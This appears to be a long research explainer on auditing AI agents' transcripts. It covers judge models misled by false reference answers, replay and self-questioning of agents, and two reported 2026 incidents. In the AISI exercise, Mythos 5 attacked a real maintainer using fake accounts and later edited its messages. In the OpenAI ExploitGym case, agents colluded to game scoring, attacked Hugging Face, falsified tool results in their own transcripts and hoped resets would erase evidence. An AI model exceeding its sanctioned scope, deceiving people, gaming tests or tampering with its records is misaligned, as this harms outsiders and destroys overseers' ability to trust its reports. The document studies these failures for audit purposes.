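| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Across four datasets and both kinds of swap, GPT-5 graded according to the false reference at least 95% of the time. The reasoning version of Qwen also followed false references more closely than the ordinary version, but model size alone made no consistent difference.

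The judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference, and their accuracy fell most on those answers. GPT-4o's accuracy of 49.8% shouldn't be read as healthy scepticism, though, because a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Such a judge would also fail an agent that gave the true answer.

Changing the instructions had mixed effects. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 48.7 points lower after a random swap. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced that gap to 34.1 points, while asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from 22.0 points to 17.8.

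These prompts were meant to make the judge follow the reference, so they don't show whether telling it to check the reference would help. The nearest evidence comes from Yeadon and colleagues, whose marking prompt allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method. But the models were also told to mark strictly against the solution, and the false solutions still caused large errors.

Changing the judge is unlikely to expose a wrong answer key either. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores when the judges had a rubric, and the official answer was nearly all that mattered in that rubric. If that answer is wrong, different judges will probably agree on the wrong score.

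A judge that checks its reference also needs something to check it against. A model's general knowledge may include enough physics to spot a flipped sign, but it won't include whether a particular shop allows refunds for 30 days or 60. Judges may therefore be even less likely to notice a wrong company policy than a wrong physics solution.

### True descriptions that mislead

A correct reference answer can cause errors if it is only one of several good answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge called Kev-4B reached 88% accuracy with a reference when questions had a single right answer. On a test of precise instruction-following, where many answers could be right, it reached 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

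The same may be true of agents' tool calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six judges agreed with a rule-based scorer, both when they had a verified list of the correct calls and when they didn't. Without the list, each of the six judges agreed with the scorer only 77% to 82% of the time on the hardest requests. But seeing the list reduced overall agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because these two judges relied on it too rigidly.

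Context about permission can also make a judge too lenient. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a judge missed 31 harmful episodes, and in 27 of them it gave as a reason that the action was authorized, instructed or routine. It cited the agent's instructions in 52% of its misses, but in at most one of the 35 harmful episodes it caught. An attacker who can write part of the prompt could exploit this by adding a claim of authorization, without changing the agent's actions.

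One remedy is to add a second judge that checks the state of the computer instead of the agent's account. On the OS-Harm benchmark, withholding a verdict whenever the two judges disagreed reduced the error rate from 20% to 15% and still left a verdict in 84% of episodes. But flagging an episode whenever either judge indicated harm raised false alarms from 6 to 15 of 86 harmless episodes.

### When the auditor also creates the behaviour

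In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of audit using Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the environment for a target model. A panel of three other models then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour under study.

The auditor tried to get coding agents to do three things: obey harmful instructions mixed in with harmless tasks, use unintended workarounds on impossible tasks (reward hacking), and support a bad code change under pressure from the user (sycophancy). In one condition, the auditor had only its basic instructions and a description of the behaviour. In another, it could also browse an open-source codebase for inspiration. In a third, it could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract.

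Only reward hacking changed consistently. The table shows its average score over about 20 runs per cell.

| Auditor and target | No extra context | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

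In a follow-up, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, so the auditor seems to have learned more from the description of the benchmark than from the target's past behaviour. When the scenario was worded differently, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but access to codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues can't say whether the codebases made the auditor less inventive or made the scenario more realistic, which led the target to behave better.

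Changing the auditor's context changes the scenario it creates, and therefore what the target does, so these results don't show that the panel misjudged a transcript. In a retrospective audit, the run is already over, so a wrong description can change only the verdict. But anyone who uses a Petri score as evidence of how often a model misbehaves should report what the auditor had read, since Grok 4.5's scores ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 with the same auditor.

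### When the description is vague

When a task description is false, someone might recover the correct version, but a vague description may not have one. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked the same answer from a Thai bar exam. They agreed that its conclusions were correct, but the candidate hadn't cited the section of law that contained a good-faith exception. One examiner treated this omission as decisive and gave the answer 1, while the others gave it 7 and 8. The marking regulation didn't settle which reading was right.

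Asking more judge models may not reveal a second reading. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that where the Thai regulation did not address the issue, 22 of 26 judge models gave scores at or near those of the majority reading. None reproduced the defensible minority reading.

Judge models disagree more when the description is a long document of general principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports how three judges assessed the same 5,000 responses from OpenAI models. Each judge had the complete Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa (kappa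 for more than two raters) was 0.42. The researchers designed the requests to force a choice between competing values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 found the response compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the deliberate omission broke the rules on factual accuracy. In another case, a model gave an educational example of how banks assess loans. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the response, while o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Neither judge was always stricter, so an auditor couldn't correct for the difference by adjusting one judge's scores up or down.

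The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than the choice of judge. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a majority of judges had to flag each response, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's flag was enough. A reported violation rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor also states this rule.

### Correcting 60 flags

Suppose the shop's judge model flags 60 of 1,000 transcripts because the agent refunded more than $100 without asking a supervisor. The auditor picks 20 of the 60 at random and compares them with the instructions the agent actually received. In eight cases, those instructions included a standing approval for refunds on a recalled model of headphones, which the judge's copy of the policy omits. The other 12 are real violations, so

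estimated violations among the flagged transcripts = 60 × 12 / 20 = 36

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 24 to 46. Because the eight false alarms have the same cause, the auditor can improve this estimate by searching all 60 transcripts for the recalled model.

Checking the flagged transcripts can only lower the count of transcripts with violations. Suppose the judge's copy of the instructions also omits a rule that refunds must go back to the card the customer paid with. The judge wouldn't flag a transcript for breaking that rule, so checking the 60 flagged transcripts could miss every breach of it. To estimate how many violations the judge missed, the auditor also has to compare a random sample of the 940 unflagged transcripts with the real instructions.

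If a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts contains two violations, the judge missed about 940 × 2 / 100 ≈ 19, and the estimated total is 36 + 19 = 55. That is close to the original 60 only because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. The number missed is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 66. Even if the sample contained no violations, the judge could still have missed up to about 28, by the rule of three.

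The auditor could instead rerun the judge on all 940 with a corrected policy. This would probably find some of the missed violations, but the auditor would still need a sample to estimate how many the second run missed. The people checking the sample would also need the real instructions. If they used the judge's copy of the policy, they would repeat the judge's mistakes and make it appear more accurate than it was.

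### Checking the description

Before judging anything, the auditor should recover the exact prompt the agent received, including later user messages and any rules files the agent was supposed to follow. The judge's instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* are a useful guide to what counts as permission. Under them, a user's approval covers what the agent has just proposed, from that point on. Enthusiastic questions, earlier approvals for different work, and clear reports after the fact don't count as permission.

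Even the exact prompt can be too little to judge a run by. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the agents couldn't see the facts that made certain actions forbidden, and each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. An auditor who had only the prompt might find nothing wrong with those runs. To identify the violations, the auditor would also need the company's policy and records.

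The auditor should then test the description on known cases, as benchmark auditors test a grader. For example, the accountant could apply the 30-day policy to 20 old refunds that a supervisor had reviewed at the time. If the policy ruled out every approved refund made between days 31 and 60, that would show the 30-day limit was outdated. The known cases should also include failures. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* describes a Polish study in which a judge model with the official criteria gave three legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

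A fairly small set of known cases can be enough for calibration. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that using 30 to 100 essays with human marks corrected most of the error that calibration could correct. It recommends rescoring a fixed set on a schedule, because an update to a judge model can shift its marks.

If the correct description is uncertain, the auditor can judge the run under each plausible version. Suppose the 60 days could start at purchase or delivery, and the headphones took three weeks to arrive. The refund came 62 days after purchase but 41 days after delivery, so it broke the policy if the period started at purchase and complied if it started at delivery. The auditor should write out both readings, since a panel of judges may all choose the same one. If the verdict is the same under every plausible reading, the auditor can report it without settling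 which reading is right. Here the verdict changes, so the correct verdict is "undecidable" until the shop establishes which date starts the 60 days.

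## Can replaying or questioning the system fill the gaps?

When the records aren't enough to settle a claim, the auditor may still have access to the system that produced them. The accountant could have the customer-service agent handle the headphones request again and see whether it asks for approval, or could ask the agent whether it asked for approval the first time. A replay can be good evidence of what an agent tends to do and what changes its behaviour, but it can't show what happened in the original run. The agent's own answer is usually even weaker evidence.

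### How a replay works

To replay the refund, an engineer at the shop would:

1. restore everything the agent had before the missing step, including the customer's messages, the system prompt, the earlier tool results and the order database, and connect the agent to a copy of the payment tool that can't move real money;
2. let the agent continue from there 20 times and count how often it asks for approval;
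3. change one thing, such as deleting the approval rule from the system prompt, and run it another 20 times;
4. compare the two counts.

One run of each kind wouldn't be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

Suppose the agent asks for approval in 19 of 20 runs with the rule and two of 20 without it. The rule clearly affects the agent's behavior, and the agent usually follows it, but the headphones refund could have been one of the exceptions. In the earlier example, an agent skipped 10% of required approvals and the log recorded 90% of those given, so a missing entry meant a 53% chance of a violation. If the replays lower the estimated skipping rate to 5%, that chance falls to 34%. But one skipped approval in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the chance of a violation could be anywhere from 1% to 77%.

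### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Replay can also test an explanation of why a run failed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) applies the judge's proposed correction and checks whether the agent then succeeds, so it does not need the expert labels or planted faults that the fault-location studies described earlier relied on.

The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop. They compensate customers for late deliveries, apply product recalls to the right orders, and record damaged stock as losses. Each task has traps, such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name, or a memo that changes the promised delivery dates but has a dull title. In the hardest tasks, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten date. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent for refunds, so scoring doesn't require a judge model.

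The model making the diagnosis receives the task, the agent's instructions and the whole failed run. It is told that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. The software then confirms that every recorded tool result comes out identical, restores the state before that step, and executes the replacement. The original agent continues five times without further help. As a control, the software replays the agent's own action at that step and lets the agent continue another five times.

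causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The control matters because agents often recover by luck. When the software restarted failed runs at a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of them succeeded.

In one of the runs, the agent worked out what a customer was owed for several late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The 13 models in the study made these diagnoses:

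| Diagnosis | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
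| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Corrections at two steps repaired the run, so one of them would have been marked wrong if judged against an expert's label for a single decisive step. The score measures whether a correction works, and a correction can work without fixing the earliest cause.

Across 62 failed runs, corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, led to success 55.8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for the controls. The difference, called causal repair, was 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 points, but reached 47.4 when it could reason for longer. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model.

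Post-hoc diagnosis was therefore useful but far from reliable, even with a complete record. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Agreement between models was also a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but came eighth in repairing them.

These results cover only failures that recur. The agents had 124 clean failures, in which they finished the task wrongly without running out of steps or hitting a technical error. Canale and Soulis kept the 62 in which the agent tended to fail again, both from the start and when restarted before its first irreversible action. The other half were too unstable for a replay to give a clear answer. Failures by stronger agents may be even harder to reproduce. Qwen 3.8 Flash had few failures in a follow-up,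 and only three recurred when it tried the tasks again from the start. In replays of those three, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

UK AISI used replay to investigate an incident in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a computer-security exercise 122 times with seven models. It found that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

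In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent had failed to get into the simulated network by the intended methods. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent then noticed a machine in that network regularly contacting GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and wrongly concluded that an unrelated project there was part of the exercise.

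The agent's instructions were to find a hidden string and to try other methods if the first ones failed. They listed three simulated networks as targets and a few machines as off limits. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI hadn't told the models to avoid the internet. An assessor who checked the run only against the list of forbidden machines might therefore have passed it, even though the maintainer was never among the targets.

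During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas". In August, AISI said it didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. If the agent attacked only because it thought the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI.

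The researchers started from the notes that replace an agent's earlier transcript when it becomes too long, as they stood just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They changed misleading words such as "persona" to neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and others that the agent was on the real internet. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while another model without internet access simulated the results of its tool calls. The researchers did 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16. In separate trials, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

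After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued attacking or preparing an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did one or the other in three of 25 runs.

Anthropic ran its own replays from the transcript. The table combines its results, as Infobae reports them, with AISI's.

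| Replay | Change to what the agent saw | Mythos 5 attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before the attack | None | 83% |
| Anthropic, before the attack | Warning that its actions could harm real people | 13% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | None | 98% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | Evidence that the developers were real | 95% |
| AISI, attack under way | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| AISI, attack under way | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 12% |

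The two sets of replays seem consistent, although their methods differed. A warning made a large difference before the attack began, but evidence about the target made almost none in AISI's replays, which started after the agent had posted a message meant to trick the maintainer into running harmful code. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum" and attributes it to the agent's progress notes, which made its strategy look as if someone had already validated it.

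The replays are fairly strong evidence that correcting the mistake about the maintainer at that late stage would not have stopped Mythos 5. They don't establish what the agent believed in July. Even AISI's runs with no clarifications differed from the original, because the researchers had already made the notes more neutral.

### What can make a replay misleading

Replaying requires the same model, which its provider may have retired or updated. A closely related model can be a poor substitute. AISI also built 100 simulated security exercises to test whether models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. An auditor who had only the newer model might have concluded that the July attack was a rare event. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's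 replays from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

The environment may also have changed. Canale and Soulis could restore theirs exactly, since it was a deterministic program, but nobody can return a real maintainer to his or her state on 26 July. Järviniemi and colleagues based the simulated tool results on the original transcripts where they could, but once the agent did something new, the simulator had to invent a response. Gaps in the log cause a similar problem. If the headphones log had lost the supervisor's reply, the engineer would have to guess what the agent had received before it paid.

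A model may also recognise the replay as a test. In the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the incident replays. A model that treats its targets as fake may attack more often than it would in real use, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote more often that they might be in such a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

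They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Mythos 5 had written the same about a real person. OpenAI found models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

### Asking the system what it did

A model that answers questions about an old run usually has to rely on the transcript, much like any other reader. If the headphones log shows no approval request, the agent can only guess whether it asked for approval.

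The accountant can measure how informative such an answer is. Suppose the shop takes old refunds with complete logs, hides the approval entries, and asks the agent whether it had approval for each one. If the agent answers "yes" for 95% of the refunds that had approval and 80% of those that didn't, a "yes" for the headphones lowers the chance of a violation only from 53% to 48%.

AISI's experiments give reasons for caution about such answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would cause real harm, so their answers didn't predict what they would do. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

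The model's reasons were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated, then searched the models' answers for them. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed to a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability doesn't seem to explain them.

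All the invalid arguments supported continuing the attack, which the researchers interpret as a form of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the maintainer was a real person and there was less need for bad arguments to reach that conclusion. A further test is more persuasive. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 attacks, and it increasingly described the maintainer as simulated. A judge model that read only the tool calls and results found that the new evidence pointed to a real person in 18 of the 25 runs and supported the agent's answer in only one.

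Questioning a system afterwards can also elicit ideas that had no visible role in the run. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of the 100 exercises. When the researchers later asked what the exercise was for, it described an alignment test 45% of the time. It's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether it had suspected a test during the run without writing that down, or whether the question prompted the idea.

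Agents have also misrepresented their conduct to other people. During the July attack, the agent used the fake accounts to assure the maintainer that the code was safe. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the agent edited its earlier messages after someone publicly challenged the activity. AISI discovered the incident through unusual data transfers, which its security team could investigate without relying on anything the agent had written.

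Reasoning the model wrote during the run is better evidence than an answer it gives later. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this reasoning crucial to their investigation, but acknowledge that it comes from the model under investigation and is hard to verify. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because the agent's reasoning made it look legitimate. An auditor can reduce this risk by having one judge assess the actions without seeing the reasoning.

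The auditor should also check what the agent had been told before deciding how much weight to give its excuse. In four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude's claim that the targets were simulated therefore started from something the testers had said, whereas the agent in AISI's exercise had mostly inferred it.

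Some text in a transcript may not come from the agent. In AISI's replays with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts contained a refusal to continue, and so did the transcript of the original attack. The researchers think these refusals came from a separate model that was supposed to summarise the agent's reasoning. If so, an auditor who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that the agent had objected.

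A self-report is most useful when it leads to something the auditor can check. If the agent names the supervisor who approved the $140 instead of only answering "yes", the accountant can ask that supervisor or search the approval system for the request.

### Recovering evidence from the output

An agent's emails and reports may survive even if its log is lost. The hidden signal that Nian and colleagues tested could then suggest which agent the engineer should restore for a replay, but it was right too rarely to be more than a lead.

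The signal also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. If the shop turned it on after the accountant's first questions, it would help with later refunds, but the headphones email would contain nothing to detect. More broadly, Nian and colleagues point out that only software present during the run can both observe the actions and create protected records of them.

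## What did the investigation of the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident show?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to get a passing score without solving their tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

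In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. The three investigators couldn't replay the agents' decisions because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so their conclusions rest almost entirely on logs.

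### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and could study the agents' logs only there. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. One of the seven, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, was included at OpenAI's request.

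The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had responded. It also left out the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could use. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

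OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, and the public version paraphrases many of them. The investigators could still describe the terms of their access and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgment, and they wrote that it had not.

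That right isn't standard. METR and Redwood carried out a separate review at OpenAI that summer, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This made them useful for learning how the attack worked, but a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part.

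To estimate how much was missing from the 285 transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which it considered a slight underestimate. The 285 transcripts therefore contained well under half of the relevant activity.

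For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple text search for use of the message board during the incident. Some were already in the first set, and together the two sets held about 1,300. The larger set changed several readings:

- After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They could now trace assignments from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.
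- They discovered that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this.
- They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it turned out to be an agent's name.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Cotra as saying that the team's view "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organized themselves. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the two days it first planned, the report would have been wrong about much of this or left it out.

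The new set was still chosen by a selection rule, which affects what its percentages mean. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the unsanctioned message board as the attack developed joined in, but these agents had already found the board and stayed on it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Neither percentage shows what the other agents would have done if they had found the board.

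### Measuring what the transcripts missed

The investigators could estimate coverage because every message on the board should also appear as an action in its author's transcript. They drew another 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding file transfers, and had an AI agent search the full set of transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
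| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset of its machine had erased that part of the run | 2 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when it did so | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These counts add up to 101. The most likely reason is that one message, sent by a background script after its author's transcript ended, appears in two rows. The accompanying text gives a total of 100, with 93 messages that have a located action, six that have an author but no action, and one that has neither.

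With 93 of 100 sampled actions located, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is 86% to 97%, which is consistent with Wijk and colleagues' estimate of "a bit over 90%". They also believe the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample estimate is 99%, with an interval of about 95% to 99.8%, so this claim is likely but not certain.

A failed search in this check doesn't prove that the transcript is missing, since OpenAI found twice as many authors for the same 15 messages. And because the sample came from the board, the check couldn't detect agents that attacked Hugging Face but never posted on the board. The investigators found some communication through other channels, though they think it was a small share of the total.

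The gaps may also be related to the agents' conduct. Resets erased the most recent part of a transcript, and some agents hoped to use them to remove evidence. The investigators found no case where an agent deliberately caused a reset, but there was weak evidence that the agents' own tampering experiments led to some of them. A second method suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board. The investigators lowered this estimate to between 3% and 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction.

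Many runs also stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the leading coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why. They also didn't closely examine what agents submitted at the end of their runs, so they can't tell how many would have tried to pass off a false solution as genuine.

### Reconstructing the time of each action

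The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, the investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and assumed that the steps between those points were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again ten steps later at 10:20, they would date the fourth of those steps to 10:08.

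They tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where estimation was easy. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for all 20 were within a few minutes.

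The method is accurate enough to show that most of the board's activity had shifted to the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. It is less reliable for working out which agent did something first. One falsified entry appeared to date from before the board existed, and the investigators suspect a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a mistaken classification.

### Falsified entries

Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Every falsification the investigators saw was a small test of this kind and easy to recognize.

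The count of 96 cases is a minimum, because the investigators couldn't exclude subtler ones. The better a falsification works, the less of it is visible in the transcript. They had searched with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trouble following the complicated background activity and missed several examples that the investigators knew about. Some of the evidence could also be in the missing parts of the transcripts.

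The investigators give two reasons to doubt that there was much more tampering. Preparing a falsification left visible traces in the transcript. They would also expect a gradual progression from crude tests to undetectable tampering, but found no cases in between. This is a fairly good argument against widespread tampering, but a weaker one against a few skilful cases, since it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol noticing the intermediate cases.

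The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by the 19th agents had gained permissions that probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents did so, because the agents had little reason to try and the transcripts show only failed attempts, but the investigators had no transcripts from those last days.

### How the AI analysts failed

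Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the agents and took no other payment.

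These agents made serious mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier was so poor at separating attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer that the investigators merged the two categories. This was sensible because the combined figure is less detailed but more likely to be right.

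The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had labelled it routine diagnostics. One analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. In The Indian Express, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous".

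This bias matters most for findings that something was rare. The investigators report that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, and that only three to six considered alerting one. Both findings come from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the report includes no measurement of how many cases those searches missed. A model that interprets other agents' behavior charitably would probably miss more cases than it invented. Findings supported by a quotation that a person has read, such as an agent's remark that only the target server was authorized, are much more reliable.

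GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts, but thinks this will probably change with future models. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

They believe that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done a comparable investigation by hand in the time available. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its records. It relied particularly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a different developer, according to the company's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Where the two analyses agree, their findings are less likely to be the result of a blind spot specific to OpenAI's models.

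### Impossible tasks and a check that didn't exist

An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. The benchmark's developers didn't intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), citing OpenAI's report, states that before the incident none of the company's models had correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that those tasks accounted for 93% of the discussion on the message board.

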